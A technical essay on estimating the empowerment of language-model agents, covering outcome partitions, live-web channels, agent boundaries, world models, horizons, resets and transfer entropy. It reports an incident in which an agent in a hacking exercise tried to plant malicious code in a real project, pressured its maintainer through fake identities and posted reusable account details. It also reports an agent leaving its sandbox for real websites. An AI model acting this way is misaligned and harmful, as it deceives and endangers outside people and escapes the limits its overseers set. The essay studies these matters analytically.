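Removing exact copies of the agent's message from a tool's output doesn't discount all echoed text, because a tool could return the message in translation or in code. A broader filter that removes everything derived from the message would also remove real effects. For example, a database that stores a customer's record and then displays it can return exactly the same text as an echo command. Storing the record also changes the database, but detecting that change requires some description of the world behind the interface.

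The opposite error is to miss effects that never come back as text, like the box that an agent can push but not sense. The maximum does cover agents that check their work, however. A command that deletes a file usually prints nothing, but the deletion counts if the agent can list the folder afterwards within the horizon.

A programmer can also change an agent's empowerment by rewording a tool's replies. If Y's tool returned "done" every time, and no other tool reported the state of the services, Y would have zero bits of empowerment at the interface but would still control the same ten services.

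### Whether more bits mean more useful options

Bits count differences without regard to their value. Ji and colleagues investigated when a high count nevertheless implies that an agent can adapt to new tasks. In their set-up the agent already has a collection of skills. Someone then draws a reward for each state at random, and the agent picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Adaptation, J, is the average reward it obtains this way. For a finite set of states with independent, normally distributed rewards of mean zero, spread evenly over the states, they prove that

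$$J \ge \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.8,$$

where Z is the skill and S₊ is the state at a random later time. The formula uses natural logarithms, and in bits it guarantees about 0.34 units of reward per bit. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* relies on a similar assumption of uniformly distributed rewards when it presents empowerment as a proxy for capability.

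The guarantee is weak when there are many outcomes. For agent Y, which can reliably reach any of 1,024 outcomes, the bound is about 3.4 units of reward, but the exact value of J is about 104. Ji and colleagues conclude that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over a few distinguishable regions.

What counts as an even spread of rewards depends on which states the analyst lists. Ji and colleagues partly allow for this by making the variance of each state's reward proportional to the number of states. Splitting every state in two then leaves the distribution of returns unchanged, provided each skill divides its time equally between the two halves. If the reward variance were fixed, the same split would halve the variance of the return.

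But the partition still matters when the agent controls which half it reaches. An even spread over the contents of X's machine gives every possible scratch file its own independent reward, so being able to write any file is valuable. If rewards depend only on the services, that ability has no value. Ji and colleagues prove that in such cases information can grow without limit as an agent gains skills while adaptation stays at exactly zero, because the rewards vary only in ways that the skills don't affect.

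Even when rewards are evenly spread, an agent with more bits of empowerment may adapt less well. In one example, an agent can reach either of two states with certainty, which gives it 1 bit. Another agent aims for one of three states and succeeds 77% of the time, which gives it 0.57 bits. The expected best reward is 0.80 for the first agent and 0.95 for the second.

That comparison also depends on the list of states, because Ji and colleagues scale each agent's rewards to its own number of states. If both agents' rewards were scaled for three states, the first would lead by 0.98 to 0.95. The general point still holds, because if the second agent succeeded 80% of the time, it would lead by 1.03 to 0.98 with only 0.66 bits.

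In continuous worlds there is no such guarantee for smooth rewards. Ji and colleagues construct a world in which each of K skills leads to a different point inside a small ball. Because the points are all distinguishable, empowerment grows without limit as K increases. But if reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the returns of any two skills differ by at most about twice the ball's radius. With a million skills, a radius of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has 19.7 bits of empowerment, but choosing the best skill over the worst gains at most 0.002 units of reward.

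Text is discrete, but many of its outcomes have almost equal value. An agent that can word an email confirming a meeting in a million ways has about 20 bits of influence over the recipient's inbox, but perhaps hardly any over whether the meeting takes place. Accounting for the similarity between messages requires a measure of distance between texts. Text embeddings, which represent passages as lists of numbers, provide one, but they amount to a partition of outcomes learned from data.

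### What stating the resolution repairs

Some authors state the partition openly. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* defines "ε-empowerment", for which the analyst either sorts observations into cells of size ε or assumes a stated amount of noise. Under its convention, the agent's observations are the standard output, and anyone who uses the full environment state instead should say so. It describes its results as relative to a benchmark. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to the sensor, which keeps the capacity finite.

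If a paper states which outcomes it treats as different, other researchers can reproduce its empowerment estimate and see which differences contribute to it. They could notice, for instance, that a large increase came from adding a tool that echoes its input.

The exact resolution may not matter much when comparing different states of one system. *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to the safe control of mobile agents, adds normally distributed noise of a small fixed size to a deterministic system. The noise contributes the same constant to the capacity at every state, so changing its size shifts all the values equally and doesn't change which state is most empowered.

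Rounding is less reliable. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with outcomes rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach two different outcomes, but from 1.0 it can reach only one, although the line is the same everywhere. A rule that labels a website "slow" when a page takes more than two seconds to load would have the same effect. An agent that can change the loading time by a tenth of a second would seem to have influence only when the time is near two seconds.

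Resolution can also reverse which of two agents has more empowerment. Suppose one agent can set a single dial from 0 to 1,000, and another can set two dials, each from 0 to 10. At a resolution of 1, the first agent has about 1,000 distinguishable settings (10.0 bits) and the second has about 100 (6.6 bits). At a resolution of 0.01, the first has about 100,000 (16.6 bits) and the second has about 1,000,000 (19.9 bits). The argument in *C-STEP* doesn't rule out this reversal, because each extra dial adds a term that depends on the resolution.

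For text, it is not clear what the resolution should measure. Changing one letter turns "now" into "not", while two emails with no sentence in common can make the same request. The ranking of X and Y also reverses between two conventions that an analyst could state in full. Stating the convention makes such a reversal visible, but someone still has to decide which convention fits the purpose.

Some comparisons hold under every partition. An agent with all of another's tools and some extra ones can do everything the other can, so its potential empowerment over the same horizon is at least as high. Connecting another account to a dot therefore never lowers the dot's potential empowerment, but the size of any increase depends on the partition. A notes app might add thousands of bits if the contents of the notes count, and none if only purchases do.

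## An environment made of the internet, other software and other agents

After settling the actions and outcomes, an analyst still needs the channel, whose probabilities must all refer to the same starting condition. Otherwise two actions could seem to have different effects only because the agent tried one of them on a busier day. In the maze, the analyst can easily keep the starting condition fixed by putting the agent back on its cell before trying each sequence, or can work out the results from the position of the walls.

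Estimating empowerment by trial in a noisy world means repeating each action many times from the same starting state. Estimating one probability to within five percentage points can take about 400 trials, so 100 actions could need 40,000. A language-model agent that emails a landlord to ask for a lower rent can't repeat the action this way. The landlord answers once, and nobody can undo the email to see what a politer request or no request would have produced, while a second request will reach someone who remembers the first.

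### What randomised trials can recover

Medical researchers can't give one patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment either, so they assign treatments at random and compare averages. An analyst could have many dots send randomly chosen requests to many landlords. This would estimate a channel averaged over starting conditions, whose capacity Salge and colleagues call context-free empowerment. They compare it with two other quantities:

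$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R).$$

The last term is the average of the empowerment values computed for each starting state R. The middle term is the same average when the analyst knows only a partial description of the starting state, called a context K.

Pooling records from different starting states can hide all of an agent's empowerment. Suppose an agent can either press a button that switches a service between on and off, or do nothing. Other people have left the service on half the time. From either starting state, the agent fully determines the outcome, so it has one bit of empowerment. In the pooled records, however, the service ends up on half the time whether or not the agent pressed the button, so the averaged channel has zero capacity. Recording whether the service was on beforehand recovers the full bit. Randomised trials can therefore work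 on the live web, but they understate an agent's influence unless the analyst knows which facts about the starting state matter and can observe them.

### Why the live web has no fixed channel

Many of those facts are stored on machines that belong to other people. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment and staff requests. Their installation had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows, but an agent's tools normally report only the direct result of each call. In one recorded case, updating a single incident report produced 88 audit log entries across four database tables. In another scenario, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee who already has several, and sees only that its call succeeded. One workflow then lowers the employee's security clearance, and a second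 takes away equipment that the employee is no longer cleared to hold.

When Gupta and colleagues also showed agents a log of every change to the database, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without breaking a rule rose from 4% to 30%. ServiceNow's rules are definite, and whoever runs the system can read them, but an outsider trying to work out the channel from an agent's actions to the database can't.

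The dynamics can also change during measurement. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu et al., 2026) collected web addresses from text used to train language models and found that only 15.7% passed a check that the site could be reached. Some sites had presumably closed, and others may have blocked automated visits. If a search engine updates its index on Wednesday, trials from Tuesday and Thursday belong to different channels. Running more trials reduces the statistical error but takes longer, which gives the channel more time to change.

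People and programs also adapt to the agent. This is a problem when their response depends on the agent's policy, meaning how often it takes each action overall, because the capacity calculation varies the policy while holding the channel fixed. Reactions within a single run are not a problem in themselves, because *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* allows an environment to respond to the whole history. Such an environment can include a shopkeeper who loses patience after the third message.

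Suppose a dot can either send a sales email or stay silent each day, and the outcome is whether the recipient replies that day. The recipient always replies if the dot writes on no more than one day in ten, but sets up a filter and never replies if it writes more often. An analyst who tests the dot at the lower rate finds a perfect channel with a capacity of one bit, which the dot should reach by writing on half of all days. But it would then get no replies, so its emails would carry zero bits. The most it can achieve is 0.47 bits, by writing on one day in ten. Many websites behave like this recipient. Xiao and colleagues list rate limits and measures against automated visitors among the obstacles to collecting data from live sites.

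One repair is to treat several months of emails as a single long sequence of actions. The filter then responds to the history by a fixed rule, and the capacity exists again, although computing it requires the response to every possible pattern of emails. The repair is incomplete if the recipient learned to distrust such emails by receiving them from other dots, because this dot's history doesn't contain those emails. If the other dots run the same model, a change to the model's policy also changes their behaviour. An analyst who overrides one dot's actions measures what that dot could do while the others carry on as usual. That quantity is meaningful, but the analyst can infer little from it about what the model could do if every copy changed at once.

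### Holding the other agents still

Theorists who study several agents together make the problem tractable by adopting a convention about what the others do. For example, a staircase light might have a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the light. The person upstairs has one bit of influence over the light if the person downstairs leaves their switch alone, but none if the person downstairs secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to flip it.

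*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses both kinds of convention. It treats other agents' actions as noise when calculating an agent's empowerment. It finds the size and pattern of this noise by solving for an equilibrium in which every agent varies its actions to maximise its own empowerment. When an agent then selects its next action, the method holds all other agents' actions at zero.

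Zero control has a clear meaning in the paper's simulations. For two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, it means the other agent applies no torque at its hinge. In a flock of 125 agents, an agent with zero control keeps moving at constant speed and turns towards the heading of its neighbours.

For search engines, moderators and buyers, zero could mean doing nothing or carrying on as usual. An agent that advertises bicycles online, for example, has no influence over sales if zero means that buyers buy nothing, however good its adverts are. If zero means that moderators remove nothing, the agent can fill every forum with adverts. If zero means that a search engine returns no results, nobody finds the agent's website through it, but some people will if the engine keeps its current ranking. Each choice defines a channel, and the agent's empowerment depends heavily on which one the analyst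 picks.

The flock suggests the more sensible reading, in which the other agents keep responding as they normally do. But then the analyst has to know how buyers normally respond to an advert, and the convention was supposed to make that unnecessary. In the simulations, the equations of motion specify how the other agents respond. Treating buyers as noise raises a similar difficulty. The method needs a limit on how much each agent can vary its actions. It also assumes that each agent varies them to maximise its own empowerment, but people buy bicycles for other reasons.

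### Where the agent ends

The channel also depends on where the agent ends and its environment begins. Salge and colleagues give the agent an internal memory, M, separate from the state of the environment, R. A language-model agent's memory is often an ordinary file, which could be part of either M or R.

Suppose an agent can send emails, run searches, and read and write a notes file of up to 1,000 bytes. The table shows how the calculation changes depending on whether the file counts as part of the agent or part of the environment.

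| | Notes file in the environment | Notes file in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Send email, search, write notes, read notes | Send email, search |
| Observations | Replies, search results, contents of the notes | Replies, search results |
| Writing notes and reading them back | Up to 8,000 bits of empowerment | Nothing, because it is a change inside the agent |
| Emails possible in ten steps, if the agent also writes and reads its notes once | Eight | Ten |

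The agent does the same things in both columns and has the same effect on everyone else. If the file is in the environment, however, keeping notes could add far more to the agent's empowerment than everything it does by email. If the file is inside the agent, which seems more natural, a user who opens it and corrects a mistake changes the agent's memory. The agent has neither acted nor observed anything, and the interface has no symbol for such an event.

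Whether the harness belongs to the agent or the environment has more serious consequences, because the choice can change the agent's potential empowerment. Suppose the harness blocks any command that would delete files outside a project folder. If it belongs to the environment, the block works like a wall in the maze: the agent can write the command, but the files stay, so its potential empowerment over them is lower. If the harness belongs to the agent, and the actions are all the commands the computer would accept, the block is part of how the agent chooses its actions. Potential empowerment doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so the block leaves it unchanged, just as a habit of walking north would.

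The boundary around the model suits someone worried about an attacker who can manipulate only what the model writes, because the harness would still block the command. If the attacker might also take over the harness, the wider boundary is the right one.

The action set also depends on whether sub-agents, which are models that the main model instructs, count as part of the agent or the environment. If a sub-agent is part of the environment, the main model's instruction is an action and the sub-agent's report is an observation. If it is part of the agent, its own tool calls are actions and the instruction is an internal message.

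When copies of a model run in parallel, their total empowerment depends on whether they are measured together or separately. If two copies each control one of the two switches for the staircase light, together they have one bit of influence over it. Measured separately, each has one bit if the other stays idle, for a total of two, and zero if the other flips its switch at random. Salge and colleagues note that several actuators can always be treated as one, so the formula applies equally well to the combined agent and the separate ones. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* doesn't settle the choice either, because it treats agent and environment symmetrically.

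### Local dynamics and sandboxed copies

Defenders of empowerment can reply that computing it doesn't require a model of the whole internet. Salge and colleagues describe the measure as local, meaning that the dynamics around the agent are enough to compute it. The example of an agent that repairs code in one folder supports this, because its commands, the files and the test results form a small system that an analyst can describe.

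Physical simulations can ignore distant agents because influence weakens with distance. In the flock, the nearest neighbours affected an agent several trillion times more strongly than the most distant ones, so leaving the distant ones out changed almost nothing. Computer networks have no comparable rule. An email reaches another continent as easily as the next room, and a change to a popular software library can affect thousands of companies its author has never heard of.

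Locality also depends on the output variable. If the outcome is the text that the agent reads next, an analyst needs only the probabilities of that text and can treat everything further away as a source of noise. State-space empowerment loses this advantage when the state includes a recipient's inbox or a company's database, because those remote records are part of the outcome.

A sandbox, a closed copy of the software an agent uses, resolves more of the objections. The analyst can save its state, try one action, restore the state and try another. Because the analyst owns the machines, no part of the state is hidden. Gupta and colleagues wrote clean-up functions that delete what each task created, so that other researchers can repeat the experiments. State-space empowerment is well defined in a sandbox with a fixed interface and a fixed number of steps.

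A result computed in a sandbox describes the sandbox, and how well it applies to the real environment depends on what the sandbox leaves out. A sandboxed code repository can behave almost exactly like the original, but a sandboxed shop has the real shop's software without its customers, so somebody has to write a program that simulates them. The sandbox then has definite dynamics because its designer decided how customers respond.

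### Learned world models

A learned world model, often itself a language model, can fill some of these gaps by predicting the environment's next response from the history and the agent's latest action. An analyst can use it to try a thousand different actions from the same starting condition, which no live website allows.

Models predict some environments much more accurately than others. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tested models on predicting the next response in seven kinds of environment. A judge model scored each prediction from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the real response. The best scores were 70.10 for tool calls and 68.49 for software engineering but only 37.82 for web search, which the Qwen Team attributes partly to constantly changing web content. The judge also treated some different responses as equivalent: any plausible timestamp counted as correct, although file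 contents had to match exactly. When the team used its world model to train other agents, the training worked well only if the world model received a detailed description of the initial state. For a live system, much of the information needed for that description is on other people's machines.

Predicting several steps ahead is harder. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a simulated company's cash, subscribers, business customers' seats and open issues after a series of management actions. Their method predicts a list of changes for each action and applies them in order. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model trained to predict one step at a time from the raw history, and a rule that repeats the last known values.

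| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Do predictions follow the actions supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last known values | 90.11 | 74.63 | 59.20 | No, by construction |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.67 | 81.31 | 69.46 | Not tested |
| Trained model, one step at a time | 92.48 | 84.34 | 70.28 | No |
| Trained model, list of changes | 93.76 | 88.07 | 81.73 | Yes, slightly |

The first row shows that such scores can mislead when used to judge a channel. A rule that always repeats the last values predicts the same outcome for every action, which implies that the agent has zero empowerment. Yet it scores 90 out of 100 at one step, less than four points below the best model.

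Wang and colleagues therefore tested separately whether predictions depended on the actions. They split each company's history into three branches, including one with aggressive growth and one with cost cutting, and asked models to predict the outcome of one branch given its actions. Only their full method matched predictions to the right branch significantly better than a forecaster that ignored the branch. Two of the trained models did significantly worse than that forecaster, so an empowerment estimate made with either would mostly reflect the model's mistakes.

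Other tests also find that errors accumulate, though not everywhere. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents complete tasks inside a trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the environment it imitated. In a household game, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents acting directly in the game. In a simulated online shop, where search results are more varied, the figure was 67%. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that three models from 2024 and 2025 could pick the correct next screen from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time, but wrote workable plans for whole procedures in only 50% to 65% of cases. Retrieved tutorials raised the second figure to between 85% and 95%. The two tasks differ too much for the drop to measure error per step, but the improvement shows that much of the difficulty was missing knowledge about particular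 software.

A gradual decline in average accuracy can hide sudden failures. In Song and Cai's *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), agents worked on artificial tasks whose true state was known at every step. Near a critical level of difficulty, adding a single step could turn success into failure. The agents lost track of the state before their actions became invalid. Stronger models reached this point later. If a simulator built on a language model fails in the same way, empowerment estimates could be reasonable at one horizon and meaningless at a slightly longer one.

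A world model can have the highest possible accuracy and still imply the wrong capacity. The faulty lamp does the opposite of its switch 11% of the time, so a model that always predicts the more likely result is right 89% of the time, and no predictor can do better. Yet the model describes a lamp that never fails, which implies a capacity of one bit when the true value is half a bit. Capacity depends on the probabilities of all the outcomes, but most of these benchmarks score a single prediction.

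A comparison with a real browser also suggests that agents can succeed too easily in simulators. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) ran four versions of an agent on 150 web tasks, both in a learned world model and in a browser. Depending on the version, between 35.6% and 51.8% of paired attempts succeeded only in the world model, and between 0.9% and 2.4% only in the browser. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because the judge that assessed the simulated runs also passed 7.5% to 10.4% of the browser runs that failed a stricter check. The rest would inflate any estimate of what the agent can bring about if that estimate were made using the world model.

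Training data can push estimates in the same direction. For *WebWorld*, Xiao and colleagues collected 293,000 runs with programs that clicked and typed at random, which is close to the ideal of driving an agent's actuators from an independent random source. But they discarded every step in which an action had no visible effect, often because a page had failed to load. A model trained on few examples of actions that do nothing may overestimate what actions achieve.

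World models are also least reliable for unusual actions. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts the results of machine-learning programs without running them. It kept failed runs in its training data because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs. This matters for potential empowerment because it also counts attacks and mistakes that rarely appear in any dataset.

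## Episodes, resets and the choice of time horizon

Even with a perfect model of the environment, an analyst has to decide when to measure the outcome. In the maze, n counts moves. Salge and colleagues define n-step empowerment on a loop in which the agent acts once, the world changes once and the sensor updates once, so n counts the agent's actions and the world's changes alike. For a language-model agent, n could count tokens, tool calls, turns, episodes or hours, and there is no fixed ratio between these units.

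### Clocks that disagree

Suppose a shopkeeper lets an agent choose whether to raise or lower the price of a kettle next Monday. The agent writes 800 tokens and makes four tool calls, the last of which schedules the price change. It stops after two minutes, and the price changes a week later.

| Clock | Length of the agent's run | When the price changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 800 | After the count has stopped |
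| Tool calls | 4 | After the count has stopped |
| Episodes | 1 | Before the next episode or several episodes later |
| Hours | 0.03 | 168 |

If the outcome is the price on the website, the agent has no influence within four tool calls and one bit of influence within 168 hours. If it had instead kept running and used a fifth call to wait until Monday, the effect on the price would be the same but would fall within a horizon of five calls.

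A complete description of the world's state would avoid the problem, because it would include the scheduled job. Once the agent has taken its last action, at time T, its actions can affect later states only through the state at T. By the data-processing inequality,

$$I(A;S_{T+k}) \le I(A;S_T),$$

so an analyst who knew the complete state could read it when the agent stopped and miss nothing. A partial description offers no such guarantee. The price carries no information about the agent's choice until Monday, when it carries one bit. Anyone who uses a partial description therefore has to wait, and only calendar time keeps running after the agent has stopped. Waiting also adds noise, since the shopkeeper might cancel the job on Sunday.

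Measuring time in turns causes a similar problem in training, where researchers often discount later rewards. *ProCredit* (2026) proves that inserting a turn that changes nothing reduces the credit earlier turns receive for later rewards, by 5% when the discount factor is 0.95. In its experiments, discounting led models to use fewer turns and lowered their accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks. An empowerment measure that discounts by turn would likewise give less weight to an effect if the agent reread a file before it occurred.

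### Choosing the number of steps

Choosing a clock still leaves the length of the horizon open. A short horizon misses delayed effects, but a long one can make every state look the same. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, calculated empowerment on a small grid and found it mostly uniform at 32 steps, because by then the agent could reach most cells from anywhere. They replace the single horizon with a weighted sum over many:

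$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=0}^{H}\lambda^k\,\mathfrak{E}_{k+1}(s).$$

Here 𝔈ₖ₊₁ is the empowerment of k + 1 actions, λ is a discount factor and H is the length of the episode. Someone still has to choose λ and H, although Schneider and colleagues say that the discounted sum removes the need to find a suitable horizon for each environment. With λ = 0.9, an agent with one bit of empowerment at every horizon scores 6.5 if the sum has ten terms and 10.0 if it has a hundred. H has no natural value for a language-model agent, because the model usually ends the episode itself by writing a final message.

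Letting the horizon n grow without limit doesn't always work either. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that empowerment "requires an arbitrary choice of horizon" and give a case in which its value depends on whether n is even. The same happens, for example, to an agent that must open one of two files on every odd step and close it on every even step. If the outcome is which file is open after n steps, the agent's empowerment is one bit for odd n and zero for even n, so it never converges as n grows.

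Turner and colleagues prefer a measure they call POWER, which is the best future reward an agent could obtain, averaged over many possible reward functions. POWER converges as the discount factor approaches one, but at smaller discount factors it too depends on the horizon. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or visit one neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its POWER is 0.67 when only the next step counts and 0.58 in the long-run limit, because it can spend at most half its time in the neighbouring state. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also finds that how much an action seeks power depends on the discount rate.

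### What a reset restores

A reset can restore the model's context, its sandbox or both. A personal assistant might start each day with an empty context but keep its computer as it was. A benchmark usually restores both, so every run starts from the same files and text. Resetting the context or sandbox doesn't restore the outside world, including other people's inboxes, public websites and what people remember.

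Clearing the context can change what an agent achieves in an unchanged environment. In a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* varied how many earlier steps the agent could see. Effective empowerment rose from about 0.3 bits when the agent saw none to about 0.4 bits when it saw three.

Restoring the sandbox undoes only what happened inside it. In the same paper's tests of agents on a private copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the copy in 43 of 106 runs and went to outside sites, most often the real Reddit.

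The standard definition assumes one continuing process. In the loop that Salge and colleagues describe, the environment's state and the agent's memory carry over from one step to the next and are never reset. An analyst can add a sandbox reset to the environment's dynamics, but clearing the context is harder to include because it changes the agent rather than the environment.

Some results about empowerment nevertheless require the agent to restart from the same state before every attempt. Ji and colleagues prove one such result, that potential empowerment measures how much committing to the right skill reduces the number of attempts an agent needs to reach an outcome. An agent that controls ten services needs 1,024 attempts on average to hit a particular combination if it picks settings at random, and one attempt if it picks the right setting. Its empowerment is the difference between the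 logarithms of these two numbers, log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 1, which is 10 bits.

They also define a version without restarts, in which the agent finishes one skill at a random time and begins another from wherever it is. That version needs a second discount factor, applied per skill instead of per step. On their grids, both versions gave high values to the openings between rooms.

### Two bits and a reset

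Suppose an agent writes a 0 or a 1 to a file in its sandbox and, independently, a 0 or a 1 to a public code repository. It then reads both values back, and the episode ends. Its actions can produce four combinations of values, so it has two bits of influence over the state and two bits over what it observes.

The harness then clears the context and restores the sandbox. The file returns to its original contents whatever the agent wrote, but the repository keeps its value, so influence over the state falls to one bit. The next episode opens with the same text in every case, so influence over observations falls to zero unless the new episode reads the repository, which brings it back to one bit. If one episode in ten reads the repository, and the chance of reading it doesn't depend on its contents, the capacity is 0.1 bits.

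The formula that Abel and colleagues use can give zero even when the agent reads the repository in the new episode. It counts only the information an observation adds to earlier ones, and the agent had already seen the value before the reset. The formula gives one bit only if the history restarts with the new episode.

If the agent also recorded both values in a notes file that survives the reset, the result depends on whether the two episodes count as one agent and whether the notes count as part of the agent or part of its environment.

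| How the analyst counts | Influence over the state after the reset | Influence over what the model reads next |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, with the notes inside it | 1 bit | 1 bit if it reads the repository, otherwise 0 |
| One agent, with the notes in its environment | 2 bits | 2 bits if it reads the notes |
| Two agents, one per episode | 2 bits | No value for the earlier agent, which observes nothing after its episode |

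If the episodes count as two agents, the notes are part of the earlier agent's environment, and whatever the later agent does with them is the earlier agent's effect on another agent. Both episodes may have the same model, user and instructions, but the definition of empowerment doesn't specify which of these makes them one agent.

A test in July 2026 showed that resetting a sandbox does not undo what an agent has done outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a hacking exercise in sandboxes with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, but it still had to work with GitHub, which hosts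 the project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the people the agent had contacted. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

One agent had also posted public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those later runs were like the episode that reads the repository. They also started from a different state than the earlier runs, whereas estimating a channel from repeated trials requires each trial to start from the same state.

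### Discounted horizons

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, like Ji and colleagues, uses a random stopping time set by a discount factor γ. The choice of γ can change which states have the highest empowerment, and therefore where an agent seeking empowerment would go. On a grid of two rooms joined by an opening in one corner, Ji and colleagues found that empowerment was highest in the middle of each room with γ = 0.5 (an average stopping time of about two steps) and at the opening with γ = 0.95 (about twenty steps).

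A random stopping time can also fall after the end of the episode. With γ = 0.9 and 15 turns left, about 21% of them would. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* takes the later observation from the same run, so an effect that arrives after the run, such as Monday's price change, doesn't count.

An analyst could discard the times after an episode ends or assume that the final state lasts. Discarding them leaves the last action with no later state to influence, even if that action publishes a report or transfers money. Assuming that the final state lasts gives the last action full credit, but also treats a temporary file as permanent.

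### When every state stays reachable

Some proofs that link empowerment to reward let γ approach one, which moves the random stopping time ever further into the future. An appendix to *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* adapts an earlier proof of this kind and concludes that the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the agent's average reward across many possible goals, including a bonus for varied actions. This bound is part of the case for using empowerment to measure capability.

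The proof assumes that the agent always has some chance of reaching every state, so the effect of any single action eventually fades. Stepping north in the maze today does not make the agent more likely to be in the northern half next year, but its goal still affects where it spends its time. In the long run, therefore, an action carries information about the future only by revealing the goal, and the proof uses this to limit the amount of information.

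That step of the proof fails when actions are irreversible. Suppose an agent can keep or permanently delete a company's only copy of its records, and chooses almost at random. The choice reveals almost nothing about the agent's goal, but it determines forever whether the records exist, which is one bit of information. This example satisfies the assumption as written, because the agent can reach either outcome from its starting state. But the proof needs the stronger assumption that the agent can still reach every state after it has acted.

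Language-model agents often take actions they can't undo, such as sending an email or publishing a password. Forced stops affect the proof in the same way. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state from which the agent can reach no other state, and a harness that ends a run when its budget runs out puts the agent in that position unless something restarts it. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

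The assumption also excludes irreversible actions, which matter most over long horizons. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so a choice the agent can immediately reverse has almost no effect on its POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* adds that in the limit where γ equals one, no action can be expected to increase an agent's POWER, although irreversible actions can still reduce it.

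Restoring a sandbox after every episode makes all its states reachable again, so the assumption can be reasonable for benchmark runs that stay inside the sandbox. It fails if the agent can send email, because restoring the sandbox doesn't undo the emails it has sent.

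## Transfer entropy as a measure of an agent's influence

Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one process improves prediction of another beyond what the other's own past provides. An analyst needs only a record of an agent's emails and what happened next to use it, even if the emails can't be undone. Schreiber proposed the measure in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), and researchers have since used it on brain recordings, financial markets and social media.

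Let X be an agent's daily posts and Y a shop's daily sales. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

$$T_{X\to Y} = I\big(Y_{t+1}; X_t^{(l)} \mid Y_t^{(k)}\big) = \sum p\big(y_{t+1}, y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)\,\log_2 \frac{p\big(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^{(k)}\big)},$$

where the superscripts stand for the last k days of sales and the last l days of posts. The fraction compares two forecasts of tomorrow's sales, one from both histories and one from the sales history alone. If the posts never improve the forecast, the transfer entropy is zero.

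Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction and excludes what a process's own past already predicts. In one of Schreiber's simulations, neighbouring sites in a chain settled into alternating between two states. Their mutual information was 1 bit, because the state of one revealed the state of the other. The transfer entropy was zero, because each site's own past already predicted its next state. In data from a sleeping patient, Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but added that both could be responding to some external trigger.

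Empowerment depends on what would happen if someone set the agent's actions, whereas transfer entropy uses the probabilities recorded under the policy the agent happened to follow. Closed-loop empowerment nevertheless maximises a similar quantity, directed information, which *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) describes as essentially a sum of transfer entropies. The causal reading is safer for closed-loop empowerment because its observations include everything the agent reads, whereas a record of posts and sales leaves out most of what the agent read before posting.

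### Prediction without influence, and influence without prediction

Suppose a news service publishes a random bit every minute, such as whether a share price rose or fell. Agent X repeats it at once, and agent Y repeats it a minute later. Y's earlier posts don't help to predict its next one, but X's latest post predicts it perfectly, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. Yet X has no influence on Y, which would post the same bits if X stopped posting. Conditioning on the news as well reduces the transfer entropy to zero, and Schreiber suggests this remedy for known common causes. It works only if the analyst knows about the news service and has recorded its output.

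The opposite error, missing real influence, occurs when an agent posts the same false warning about a shop every morning and customers stay away. The warning might be halving the shop's sales, but transfer entropy is zero because it cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's posts, which never vary. Effective empowerment is also zero here, as it was for the agent that always walks north, but potential empowerment is not.

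Transfer entropy can also be zero when actions vary in a regular pattern. A dot might turn the heating on at seven and off at nine every day. The heating's own history then predicts its next state, even though the house would stay cold without the dot.

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) measured this effect in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update by a fixed rule from their own state and their neighbours' states. Under the rule used, much of the row settles into a repeating background pattern, with small structures travelling across it. Transfer entropy between neighbours almost vanished in the background. But causal effect, measured by how a cell would change if someone set its neighbour's state, was about as large there as in the travelling structures.

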